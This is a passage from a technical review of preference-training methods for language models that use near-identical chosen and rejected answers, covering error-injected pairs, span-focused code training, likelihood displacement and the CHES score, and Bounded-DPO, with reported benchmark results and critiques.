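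The weighted loss helped a little even on the original pairs, where the two answers differ almost everywhere. On those pairs it gives extra weight to most of the text, so the gain can hardly come from singling out a few important tokens.

With plain DPO, the repaired pairs raised the length-controlled win rate from 16.0 to 20.6, but the raw win rate fell slightly, from 14.8 to 14.4. The trained model won about as often as before with answers that were a quarter shorter, which is an improvement if the judge favours long answers. A repaired answer probably stays close to the length of the rejected one, so length no longer distinguishes the chosen answer, and the edit has removed what Yu and colleagues call a shallow bias.

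Results with other losses partly fit this reading. The full method added 6.4 points to DPO on AlpacaEval 2, but only 2.9 to R-DPO, which penalizes length, and 0.6 to SimPO, which averages the log-probability over the tokens. IPO, which makes no correction for length, gained only 2.3, so length cannot fully explain the differences. The full method also raised the Arena-Hard score of a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, from 33.6 to 40.9.

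A baseline with a shared prefix shows that overlap between the chosen and rejected answers is not enough to improve DPO. Each rejected answer consisted of the beginning of the chosen answer followed by the fine-tuned model's own continuation. DPO on these pairs scored slightly below DPO on the original pairs in all three tasks, for example 60.9 compared with 61.3 on question answering. The shared prefix cancels in the DPO loss, which leaves two separate continuations, and the model's own is not guaranteed to be worse in a useful way.

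The preference data did not include two of the question-answering benchmarks, OpenBookQA and StrategyQA, so they provide a modest test of transfer. Plain DPO on the repaired pairs raised their scores by 0.4 and 2.3 points, and the full method raised them by 4.8 and 3.2. The model therefore learned something useful beyond the training questions. But these scores measure general accuracy, not whether the model stopped making the particular mistakes that GPT-4 had corrected.

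### Closer pairs are not always better pairs

Jiang (2025), in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, a doctoral thesis that covers the same work, includes a test of edit distance. The team sorted 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs by edit distance relative to length, divided them into six equal groups and trained Llama-3-8B on each group separately. The table gives the length-controlled win rate and the average size of the gradient for the original pairs:

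| Edit distance | Win rate, DPO | Gradient norm, DPO | Win rate, weighted | Gradient norm, weighted |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.57 | 7.68 | 3.31 | 9.40 | 5.70 |
| 0.70 | 9.49 | 4.85 | 12.49 | 8.39 |
| 0.73 | 10.50 | 4.86 | 13.27 | 8.66 |
| 0.76 | 10.01 | 5.33 | 11.47 | 9.03 |
| 0.83 | 8.57 | 6.31 | 9.81 | 8.44 |
| 0.95 | 7.91 | 13.00 | 9.90 | 9.04 |

With plain DPO, the group at 0.57, whose pairs differed least, scored lowest, and the middle groups scored highest. This suggests that smaller differences are not always better, perhaps because the closest pairs often differ too little in quality. The evidence is not strong, though, because the groups are less than 3 points apart and each has only one score.

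Repair lowered the edit distances of the four closest groups to 0.45, 0.52, 0.56 and 0.61. Their win rates with plain DPO rose to 10.82, 10.87, 12.54 and 14.34, so the win rate increased with distance among the repaired groups. The original pairs at 0.57 and the repaired pairs at 0.56 have almost the same edit distance, but their win rates differ by nearly 5 points. This gap suggests that the content of an edit matters more than its size, although the groups contain different prompts.

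Jiang and colleagues read the rise in gradient norm from 3.31 to 13.00 as a sign that distant pairs make training sensitive to individual examples. But repair brought the pairs clearly closer and left the norms in the four closest groups almost unchanged, at 3.47, 4.80, 5.20 and 5.39. Edit distance alone therefore does not determine the size of the gradient. The weighted loss did narrow the range of norms across the original groups.

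In a related measurement with identical settings, training on repaired pairs moved the model further from its reference than training on the original pairs. Part of the gain may come from this larger movement, which a different learning rate could also have produced.

Even an edit distance of 0.45 means about nine changes in a 20-token answer, while the apple pair with a single wrong number has a distance of 0.05. The instruction-following results therefore support training on related answers but provide little evidence about pairs that differ in one short span. The edits may have been much smaller in question answering, where GPT-4's output averaged 25 tokens, but the six groups come entirely from UltraFeedback.

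Huang and Goyal varied the distance by choosing different pairs from the same pool of answers. They scored each pair by

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

where $r_\Delta$ is the difference in quality according to a reward model, $e_\Delta$ the edit distance in tokens, and $p_\Delta$ the absolute difference between the answers' log-probabilities under the reference model. When they chose high-scoring pairs of Mistral answers to train LLaMA-3.2, the average edit distance fell from 526 to 339 tokens, and the quality difference fell slightly too. The length-controlled win rate still rose from 19.4% to 21.7%.

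That supports smaller distances more directly than a comparison between datasets from different models. But $p_\Delta$ also fell by more than half, so edit distance may not explain the improvement. When the team left edit distance out of the score for LLaMA-2's own answers, the length-controlled win rate rose from 22.4% to 24.0%, although the other three chat scores fell.

Very small differences occur naturally in structured extraction. Fodeh and colleagues note that a single incorrect entity type or relation label can make a record wrong. Their experiments changed the loss but did not compare edit sizes.

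### Rewards on individual tokens

Jiang and colleagues also examined the implicit rewards that the trained models assigned to individual tokens. In their example, the task is to name the first number after sorting 5, 13, 99, 1 and 22 in descending order. The DPO model's rewards were nearly uniform across the tokens, though lower for several wrong ones, including "13". The BMC model penalized the wrong tokens more clearly and gave higher rewards to the words "descending order".

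It is debatable whether this is better credit assignment. The prompt already specifies descending order, and an answer that repeats the phrase is still wrong if it then picks the wrong number. A single example also cannot show how often the rewards fall on the right tokens.

On a larger held-out set, the average margin was 0.74 for BMC and 0.54 for DPO, but the chosen answer had the higher reward only slightly more often with BMC, in 73.6% of pairs compared with 72.2% for DPO. Some of the increase in margin likely comes from the extra weight that BMC's training loss puts on changed tokens.

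### Direction in other tasks

Models are not always bad at damaging text. In *SYNFAC-EDIT*, Mishra, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 edit summaries of clinical notes. The editing model damaged reference summaries by adding false or unimportant facts or removing important ones, and repaired a smaller model's summaries by adding important facts or removing faulty ones. It listed its planned changes before making each edit.

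One doctor and two medical students checked ten samples. They judged that 54% of the edits GPT-4 proposed to make a summary less factual did so, compared with 43% of the edits it proposed to make one more factual. When the aim was damage, omissions succeeded 72% of the time and additions 35%. When the aim was repair, additions succeeded 52% of the time. The sample is too small to establish which direction is easier, but the difference goes against the explanation that Jiang and colleagues propose. Which direction is easier may depend on the kind of fault, since an editor can omit a drug from a summary without having to imagine a plausible error in reasoning.

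*VaPR* (2025) provides evidence that damaging a good answer can preserve its style. It uses targeted edits to create rejected answers for vision-language models. Even in answers of more than 100 tokens, its pairs stayed closer in wording and length than those of other methods. The comparison does not include repaired answers, so it does not show whether damaging good answers or repairing bad ones trains a better model.

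*Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) repairs a model's reasoning at the point where it fails. An editor replaces the faulty span, and the model learns to imitate the replacement given the text before it. The paper also includes a DPO version, in which the replacement is the chosen answer and the original span is the rejected one. Both spans follow the same text and the pair ends with them, so there is no shared suffix through which training could unintentionally change how the model handles a later step. The paper leaves a systematic comparison of the two losses to future work.

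## Small errors written into correct solutions

*Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, by Xu, Yu and colleagues, describes RISE (error-injected self-editing), in which a model inserts errors into its own correct solutions, one step at a time. The method targets slips, such as miscalculations, in steps that otherwise make sense. GPT-4o classified about 75% of Qwen2-7B's errors on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, as slips of this kind.

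### How RISE damages a solution

The model first attempts each problem five times, in numbered steps. Xu and colleagues pick one solution with the right final answer and one with a wrong answer to form an ordinary sampled pair. They then draw an error type at random for each step of the correct solution and tell the model to edit that step to introduce the error without mentioning it. An edit changes about ten tokens.

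Suppose the steps of the apple solution are "12 × 3 = 36" and "36 − 6 = 30". The five error types could then look like this:

| Error type | Operation | Edited step |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Replace a number | 12 × 3 = 38 |
| Substitution | Replace a value or symbol | 12 × 6 = 72 |
| Omission | Delete a term | Total = 36 |
| Order | Swap two terms | 6 − 36 = −30 |
| Symbol | Replace an operator | 36 + 6 = 42 |

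Calculation, substitution and omission errors are the main targets because they are the most frequent.

A filter keeps only edited steps whose edit distance from the original is below a threshold. The team tried thresholds from 0.01 to 0.2, which suggests that they divided the distance by length. Changing 36 to 38 in "12 apples at 3 dollars cost 36 dollars." alters one of 39 characters, or 2.6%, which would pass the threshold of 0.05 that worked best on MATH. The other thresholds lowered MATH accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

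For Qwen2, the training data includes one edited pair for each sampled pair from the same problem. For Llama 3.1, whose solutions have about three more steps, it includes three. The problems come from a pool of 8,888, mostly from GSM8K, AQuA and rewritten versions of existing benchmark problems. Qwen2-7B trained on about 4,500 samples, roughly half of which should be edited pairs.

### The loss

In an edited pair, both answers are a single step and follow the same correct steps. The margin, $M_{\text{edit}}$, counts only the tokens of that step, so the uncancelled suffix is at most the rest of it. The sampled pairs have the usual margin over whole solutions, $M_{\text{full}}$, and the full loss is

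$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(M_{\text{edit}}) - \log\sigma(M_{\text{full}}) + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[r^+ < 0]\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$$

The last term counteracts drops in the chosen text's likelihood. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$ is the text's negative log-likelihood, the same loss used for plain imitation. The term applies only when $r^+$, the chosen text's summed implicit token reward, is negative, which means that the model being trained gives the text a lower probability than the reference model does.

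For the smaller models, $\beta$ is 0.4 and $\lambda$ is 0.05. At the start of training, DPO multiplies the gradient of the chosen text by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the protective term sums over tokens, it adds 0.05 whenever it is active. It also supports the shared words before the edit, which cancel in the DPO term. Without the protective term, accuracy was 0.2 to 0.5 points lower.

### What the edited pairs add

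The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, followed by accuracy on MATH:

| Model | Before training | Sampled pairs only | Edited pairs only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2-7B | 85.4 / 52.2 | 88.3 / 58.2 | 88.0 / 58.1 | 88.4 / 59.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.0 / 48.3 | 86.8 / 49.9 | 86.6 / 50.3 | 87.9 / 51.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 86.4 / 53.6 | 87.0 / 54.2 | – | 88.6 / 54.9 |
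| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8 / 74.4 | 92.5 / 75.0 | – | 93.0 / 75.1 |

The full method raised Qwen2-7B's accuracy on MATH by 7.7 points, of which sampled pairs alone gave 6.0. Adding edited pairs gave the other 1.7 points, or 85 of 5,000 problems, but also roughly doubled the number of pairs. When the model trained on only one kind of pair, edited and sampled pairs worked equally well. Llama also scored about the same with either kind, even though it had up to three times as many edited pairs as sampled ones. Edited pairs therefore seem to be an easy way to get more training data, but there is no evidence that an edited pair improves accuracy more than a sampled one.

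The team did not report a run that replaced the edited pairs with extra sampled pairs from the same problems, which would be needed to separate the effect of the edits from the effect of more data. But more data did not always help. Using more than one edited pair per problem lowered Qwen2-7B's accuracy on both benchmarks. More sampling attempts, which brought more problems into training, also lowered it, perhaps because the model nearly always solved or nearly always failed the added problems.

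Most of the gain on MATH may not depend on the rejected text. Qwen2-7B trained only to imitate the chosen solutions in the RISE data scored 59.1%, 0.8 points below RISE. The difference was much larger on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programs, although neither model had trained on code. Imitation lowered the score from 43.9% to 31.1%, while RISE raised it to 47.5%. Training on sampled pairs alone gave 45.1%, which is four fewer of the 164 programs than RISE solved.

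In models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, RISE raised MATH accuracy by only 1.4 and 1.0 points. Neither model solved any more of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME competition.

### Which errors became rarer

Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o find and classify the first error in each wrong MATH solution. They checked 50 of its labels by hand and agreed with 46. RISE reduced substitution errors and omissions in Qwen2-7B's solutions, while training on sampled pairs alone did not. This drop is better evidence of localization than overall accuracy is, because the team had injected errors of the same kinds and the test problems were new.

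Errors outside the five types, mainly misunderstandings of the problem or of a concept, became more common after both kinds of training, though the increase was slightly smaller with RISE. Part of the increase may come from counting only the first error in each solution. If a solution no longer has an arithmetic error in its second step, a conceptual mistake in its fourth can become the first error and be counted.

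The team also trained models on three mixtures of edits, each dominated by one error type. These models scored 0.9 to 1.3 points lower on MATH than a model trained on a random mix. A model trained on edits from a prompt that asked only for "an error" scored 59.7%, almost as high as the random mix. These results suggest that variety helps, but they cover only accuracy. To test whether training on miscalculations also prevents omissions, researchers would have to train on a single error type and then count the errors of each type, as Joshi and He did with classifiers.

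### How an edit can fail

Xu and colleagues argue that mathematics is so sensitive to changes that even a small model will almost certainly introduce an error when asked to. They don't report testing this, and exceptions are easy to find in the apple solution. A model asked to swap two terms may turn "12 × 3 = 36" into "3 × 12 = 36". The edited step is still correct, but training would penalize it.

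An edit meant to introduce an error can instead correct one. RISE accepts a solution if its final answer is right, so it would accept one that miscalculates a product as 38 instead of 36 but still gives the correct total of 30. An edit might then change the 38 to 36, and training would teach the model to prefer the wrong number. The edit-distance filter would let this pair through. Recalculating the original and edited steps would catch the problem, and a short program can do that for simple arithmetic.

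A language model is a less reliable judge than unit tests, which run a function on inputs with known outputs. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4 mini's verdicts on individual functions with unit test results. The model agreed with the tests on 94.1% of failing functions but on only 52.2% of passing ones. If the same rates held for edited functions, the model would wrongly count nearly half of the harmless edits as damaging. The tests also missed some damage, catching 92.6% of the changes when the team deliberately altered the behaviour of correct functions.

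Other edits are certainly wrong but useless, such as "12 × 3 = 900", a mistake the model would almost never make. Suppose "900" has a probability of one in a million and training lowers it to one in a billion. That adds 6.9 nats to the log-ratio and, with $\beta$ at 0.4, about 2.8 to the margin. The factor $\sigma(-M)$ falls to about 12% of its starting value, and the model still answers the question as before.

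Xu and colleagues use the trained model as the editor because it should put errors where it tends to make them. However, a model told to make a mistake may write something it would not otherwise write. One can check this by removing the instruction and measuring the probability of the damaged span after the same preceding text. *Focused-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) made this measurement on programs. Its model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coder, gave the correct and faulty spans similar probabilities, so it was likely to make these mistakes.

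Later steps can also hide an error, as in the apple answer that gives the product as 38 but still ends in 30. RISE mostly avoids this by ending the pair at the edited step, although one long step can contain both calculations. The model might also correct the wrong product in the next step, and then the error would not affect the outcome.

Sampling several continuations from the damaged step and grading their final answers shows how often the model still reaches a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues generated 20 continuations from each span in their pairs. The resulting program was correct 90.02% of the time after the correct span and 3.17% after the faulty one. Part of this gap comes from how they selected the pairs, since they favoured spans that separated good programs from bad ones. A continuation can also succeed either because the model recovered from an error or because the edit did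 no damage, so the step itself still needs recalculating to tell which.

### Finding the faulty lines in code

Researchers have less need to inject errors into programs because they can run tests, collect programs that fail, and compare them with similar programs that pass.

Zhang and colleagues had the model write ten programs and a set of tests for each task. They ranked programs and tests together, so that a program scored well if it passed high-scoring tests, and a test scored well if high-scoring programs passed it. They then judged the other programs by the tests that the top program passed, so an error in the top program could carry over into the standard.

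To locate the error, they matched the beginnings and ends of a passing and a failing program and treated everything between as the faulty span. They favoured pairs with a large difference in rank and a lot of shared text. In the Qwen data, the differing span still averaged 57 tokens in the chosen program, about a third of the program. Their loss doubles the weight of this span and leaves the rejected program's suffix out of the margin.

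*IterPref* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), later renamed Target-DPO, took its preference pairs from debugging. GPT-4o wrote a task, a program and its tests, then revised the program up to five times until it passed. The passing version became the chosen answer, and an earlier failed version became the rejected one. The method found the longest sequence of lines that the two versions shared in the same order and treated the failed version's remaining lines as faulty. The loss covers every token of the chosen program but only the faulty lines of the rejected one.

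To filter out harmless edits, they removed pairs that differed only in comments or had identical syntax trees (the same code structure). They also removed pairs with more than 20 faulty lines. GPT-4o then judged whether the remaining differences affected the program's logic or only features such as variable names. These filters left 59,302 of the 104,000 samples.

### Gains over whole-program training

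The table compares DPO on whole programs with the two methods that target faulty spans. In each cell, the whole-program score comes first. Scores are comparable only within a row, because rows differ in training data and LiveCodeBench version.

| Method | Scores from | Model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Focused-DPO | Original paper | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 85.4 / 87.8 | 74.3 / 76.2 | 31.0 / 33.9 |
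| Focused-DPO | Later paper | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 84.1 / 84.8 | 71.4 / 72.5 | 17.5 / 17.9 |
| IterPref | Original paper | CodeQwen1.5-7B | 73.8 / 85.4 | 69.0 / 69.8 | 15.5 / 18.1 |
| IterPref | Later paper | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 81.1 / 80.5 | 63.0 / 63.0 | 11.2 / 11.2 |
| IterPref | Later paper | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 72.6 / 73.8 | 64.3 / 62.4 | 12.7 / 11.2 |

The later papers, by teams with competing methods, report much smaller gains. The second row comes from *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2025), and the last two come from Nechnech and colleagues. Competitors have less reason to tune a rival method carefully, so their figures may be too low.

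The large gain on HumanEval+ in the IterPref paper is also measured against a weak baseline. Plain DPO on the debugging pairs lowered CodeQwen's average over all benchmarks from 49.3 to 47.0, while IterPref raised it to 52.5. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to the identical tokens in the two programs. They also tried Code-Optimise, an existing method that samples many separate programs and pairs those that pass with those that fail. It averaged 47.6, well below IterPref.

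As with RISE, imitation explains much of the improvement. IterPref's loss covers the whole chosen program but only part of the rejected one, so most of the text they share no longer cancels out, and training reinforces it. Wu and colleagues found that imitating the chosen programs alone raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average score on HumanEval, MBPP and their extended versions from 63.6 to 80.4. IterPref with an added imitation term reached 81.9, so the penalty on the faulty lines added about 1.5 points.

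The location of that penalty seems to matter. When Wu and colleagues also penalized one or two lines on either side of the faulty ones, CodeQwen's average on the same four benchmarks fell from 82.2 to 76.4, below the 77.7 it had before training. Zhang and colleagues saw a smaller effect when they replaced their prefix-and-suffix matching with a standard file-comparison tool. The HumanEval+ score fell by 1.8 points, or three of 164 programs.

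Ren and colleagues remove one block, such as a loop or a function, from a correct program and have the model fill the gap several times, given the rest of the code. This way, they don't need to find two programs that happen to overlap. They test each completed program to see which blocks are right, then pair each wrong block with the closest right one and compute the loss only on the block. This method scored about 1.5 points above whole-program DPO on average, but it also produced many more distinct pairs from the same problems.

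Other researchers have extended the idea beyond failed tests. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes a method that focuses the loss on the tokens that distinguish secure from insecure code, and reports 19–40% fewer security issues. *SkelDPO* (2026) applies preference training to the fragments that determine how fast a program runs.

Nechnech and colleagues provide the most direct check of whether tests find the faulty code. They divided programs into functions and tested each function inside an otherwise correct program. They then took failing programs that had both passing and failing functions and replaced the failing functions with correct versions. This repaired 74.9% of the programs, while replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions repaired 32.9% and replacing functions that had passed repaired 1.2%.

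Testing individual functions also caught errors that testing the complete program missed. In a training set of 11,440 programs, the team counted 1,397 cases in which a program passed its tests although one of its functions failed its own tests. Such a function may fail only on inputs that the program's tests never use.

These labels were accurate, but training on them helped only slightly. The team used a loss that needs no pairs and added a separate term for each function. On the hard subset of BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical programming tasks, this raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 11.5% to 12.8%, or from 17 to 19 of 148 tasks.

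## When near-identical pairs lower the good answer

During preference training, the chosen answer can become less likely even while its margin over the rejected answer grows. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement. Earlier researchers had attributed it to long answers, large datasets, small models or the imitation phase that usually comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues tested the simplest possible case by training models on one prompt at a time, with single-token answers.

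### Preferring "No" to "Never"

Each prompt quoted a statement and asked whether the model would say it. The team first trained three models to imitate one-word answers to 1,000 such prompts, then trained them with DPO for 100 steps on one randomly chosen prompt. They ran this ten times for each pair of words and discarded runs in which the loss rose at any step.

With "No" as the chosen answer and "Never" as the rejected one, the probability of "No" in OLMo-1B fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. The table gives averages over the runs:

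| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Largest fall of the chosen token | Tokens with a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | – |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | – |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

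In every row, other spellings of the chosen word also gained. The same word in lower case or with a space in front of it is a separate token.

Each figure is the largest fall between any two steps, so it does not show where training ended. In Gemma, "No" finished 0.84 higher than it started. In OLMo, "Yes" had gained 0.40 after five steps, but "No" was also among the three biggest gainers at that point in four of the eight stable runs, so "Yes" had not simply taken probability from "No". By step 25, most of the probability had moved to "no" in lower case with a leading space, so OLMo ended up with the right answer in a different spelling. The rise of "Yes" was temporary, but ordinary DPO uses each pair only a few times, so training could stop while "Yes" is still raised.

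The imitation phase also made a difference. Without it, "No" in OLMo fell only from 0.98 to 0.85, and no word with the opposite meaning stood out. In Gemma, even without it, "Yes" was still among the words that gained most early on in seven of ten runs.

### Why the chosen token can fall

With independent logits, "No" could only become more likely. In a real network, however, each logit is the inner product of the hidden state $h$ and the token's output vector $w$, and training changes both. For one-token answers, a small step changes the chosen token's log-probability in proportion to

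$$(w^+ - \bar{w})\cdot(w^+ - w^-) + (1 - p^+ + p^-)\,\|h\|^2$$

Here $w^+$ and $w^-$ are the output vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens, $p^+$ and $p^-$ are their probabilities, and $\bar{w}$ is the probability-weighted average of all tokens' output vectors. The first term comes from moving the hidden state and can be negative. The second term comes from updating the output vectors. It is never negative and corresponds to the rise that independent logits would give.

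Suppose the first coordinate of each output vector stands for agreement and the second for emphasis. "Never" disagrees more strongly than "No", so the direction from "Never" to "No", which is $(1, -1)$, points towards agreement. Moving the hidden state that way changes the logits as follows:

| Token | Output vector | Probability | Change in logit | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
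| No | (−1, 0) | 0.6 | −1 | −0.7 |
| Never | (−2, 1) | 0.1 | −3 | −2.7 |
| Yes | (2, 0) | 0.3 | +2 | +2.3 |

"No" loses probability, "Never" loses more, and "Yes" gains. Updating the output vectors adds $0.5\|h\|^2$ to the change for "No", so in this example "No" falls overall only if $\|h\|^2$ is below 1.4.

Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen token's probability can never fall if the hidden state stays fixed, which agrees with the last-layer calculation by Yuan and colleagues. They use this result against Ren and Sutherland's 2024 explanation of the fall, which is that pushing down the rejected token moves probability mainly to tokens that are already likely and takes it away from the chosen one. Ren and Sutherland analysed a setting with a fixed hidden state, where the upward push on the chosen token always makes up for this loss.

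The same mechanism could affect the apple example. If the output vectors of numbers lie roughly in order of size, the direction from "38" to "36" points towards smaller numbers. Moving the hidden state in that direction could raise the logit of "34" more than the logit of "36". Whether this happens depends on how the model represents numbers.

Other pairs in the dataset can add to the drop. Suppose a second pair, for a different prompt, has "48" in the preferred answer and "50" in the rejected one. If the model also gives "48" a higher probability than "50" in the apple answer, training on the second pair tends to make "36" less likely there, even though the two pairs don't contradict each other.

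### The CHES score

Longer answers have a hidden state at every position. Razin and colleagues simplify the network by treating each of these states as a separate adjustable parameter. The change in the chosen answer's log-probability then also depends on inner products between hidden states, each multiplied by a coefficient that the model's predictions determine. On average, over 69% of these coefficients were positive in the models and datasets they examined, so they set all of them to one. This gives the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

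$$\text{CHES} = H^+\!\cdot H^- - \|H^+\|^2, \qquad H^{\pm} = \sum_t h_t(y^{\pm})$$

The vector $h_t$ is the hidden state from which the model predicts token $t$. The first term measures how closely the summed states of the two answers align, and the second subtracts the alignment of the chosen answer's summed states with themselves. A higher score predicts a larger drop. The formula matches the condition for gradient entanglement, with sums of hidden states in place of gradients.

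Suppose two three-token answers differ only in their second token. The first two hidden states are the same in both answers, because each depends only on the text before its token. Let them be $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. If the third is $(0, 1)$ in the chosen answer and $(1, 2)$ in the rejected one, then $H^+ = (2, 2)$, $H^- = (3, 3)$, and the score is 12 − 8 = 4. If the rejected answer's third state is $(1, -1)$ instead, then $H^- = (3, 0)$ and the score is 6 − 8 = −2. Both pairs have an edit distance of 1, but the score predicts more displacement from the first pair.

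If both answers end at the edited token, the two sums are equal and the CHES score is exactly 0, whatever the tokens are. Every pair in the one-token experiments therefore scores 0, although the falls ranged from 0.21 to 0.96. CHES omits the effect of the output vectors, which in a minimal pair comes from the edited tokens. It reflects only how the edit changes later hidden states.

### Does overlap between the texts predict displacement?

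According to Razin and colleagues, Pal and colleagues (2024) showed in controlled settings that training on pairs with a small edit distance can make the chosen answer less likely, and suggested edit distance divided by length as a warning sign.

Razin and colleagues tested this on ordinary preference data from UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They ranked the pairs by CHES, by edit distance, and by the inner product of the two answers' final hidden states. For each measure, they took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, from least to most similar, and trained a separate model on each group.

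On UltraFeedback, ranking the groups of pairs by CHES score perfectly matched their ranking by severity of displacement. Chosen answers gained probability in the low-scoring groups and lost a lot in the high-scoring groups. Edit distance and the final hidden states barely predicted displacement. When the team grouped pairs by either measure, chosen answers became more likely in nearly every group.

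Part of CHES's success may come from answer length. Over 99% of the inner products between hidden states were positive in Llama-3-8B, so a longer rejected answer adds more positive terms to the score. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected answer, while low-scoring pairs often had a longer chosen one. The comparison did not include length difference as a baseline, so it is unclear how much the hidden states add beyond length.

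The result is also weak evidence about pairs with an edit distance of 5%. In the test by Jiang and colleagues, even the closest sixth of UltraFeedback had an average distance of 0.57, so the closest pairs here probably still differed in about half of their tokens. Edit distance failed to predict displacement among pairs that were all far apart, which is compatible with the results in controlled settings, where the answers were nearly the same.

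A minimal edit has a raw CHES score near 0 if it hardly changes the later hidden states. That score is not necessarily high in a dataset that also contains large positive and negative scores. But Razin and colleagues also use a length-normalized version, which replaces the two sums of hidden states with averages. If the two averages have the same norm, this version cannot exceed 0, so a near-identical pair scores close to the maximum. A filter that removes high-scoring pairs might then discard most of a dataset of minimal edits, including pairs in which one answer is clearly right and the other wrong.

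### Training a model to refuse

The refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues shows how displacement can affect whole answers. They took unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of prompts that a model should refuse. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two answers to every prompt. If only one answer refused, it was marked as preferred. If both refused or both complied, a reward model chose between them.

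DPO lowered Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals, so training mostly lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another. As with "No" and "Never", some of that probability went to the opposite response. The refusal rate also fell when the training data contained only pairs of two refusals, or only pairs of two compliant answers.

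The team then trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized scores, which raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but when they kept more, the rate fell again. Training on the full dataset with an added likelihood term for the chosen answer also prevented the fall, but filtering raised the refusal rate further.

This comparison doesn't isolate the value of the CHES score. The training set had about 370 prompts, so 5% is about 18 pairs. At the stated batch size of 32, they would provide only one update, compared with about a dozen for the full set. Training on a random 5% would have been a useful control. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer also tended to score lowest, so removing pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers might have worked as well. This simpler rule is supported by another run, in which the team trained on pairs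 from other models that always contrasted a refusal with a compliant answer. The chosen answers became more likely, though the learning rate was lower.

The two refusals in a pair could differ in almost every word, so this kind of harm does not require small edits. The refusals shared the same meaning, so an edit that turns a refusal into a compliant answer might be safer than one that only makes a refusal slightly less polite, even if both change the same number of tokens.

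### Adding a likelihood term

A likelihood term with weight $\alpha$ trains the model to imitate the chosen answer. It adds $\alpha\|g^+\|^2$ to the change in the chosen answer's log-probability, but it also adds $\alpha\,g^+\!\cdot g^-$ to the change in the rejected answer's, where $g^+$ and $g^-$ are again the gradients of the two log-probabilities. The second amount is large when these gradients are similar.

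The earlier example had squared gradient lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a margin of zero, the two changes are proportional to

$$\Delta \log \pi(y^+ \mid x) \propto -0.05 + 4\alpha, \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y^- \mid x) \propto -0.20 + 5\alpha$$

The chosen answer's probability rises and the rejected one's falls only if the weight $\alpha$ is between 0.0125 and 0.04. Above 0.04 both rise, and above 0.15 the margin between them shrinks. The right $\alpha$ would differ from pair to pair.

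Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism in *Rethinking DPO*. At the common settings of $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the likelihood term added to DPO pushes the chosen answer at least ten times as hard as DPO does. The imbalance grows during training because the DPO gradient shrinks as the margin grows, while the likelihood term's weight, $\alpha$, stays fixed. When they trained a small Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback, the likelihood term drove the probability of the chosen answers towards 1 and moved the model far from its reference model.

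Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, which subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the trained model gives the chosen answer a lower probability than the reference model does. Cho and colleagues object that the model can still minimize this loss by driving the rejected answer's probability to zero. In a toy task with four prompts, the penalty stopped the chosen answers' probabilities from falling but hardly raised them.

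### Bounded-DPO

Cho and colleagues limit how much a model can gain from lowering the rejected answer. In their Bounded-DPO, a mixture of the trained and reference models replaces the trained model's probability for the rejected answer:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y^- \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)$$

They usually set $\lambda$ to 0.5, so the mixture's probability can never fall below half of the reference model's. Lowering the rejected answer's probability can therefore add at most $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, to the log-ratio difference. Lowering it to a tenth of the reference model's probability already gives 86% of that.

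With a one-token edit, reaching a margin of 2 under plain DPO meant lowering the probability of "38" to about one in a billion. Under Bounded-DPO, lowering it that far brings almost no further reward, because "38" can contribute at most 0.69 nats. Raising the probability of "36" from 0.6 to 1 contributes another 0.51, so the margin cannot exceed 0.12 if $\beta$ is 0.1 and nothing else changes.

The mixture also limits displacement. If training on a single pair never increases the loss, the chosen answer keeps at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its original probability, so it loses at most half when $\lambda = 0.5$. This guarantee does not cover every pair in a larger dataset, because the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises.

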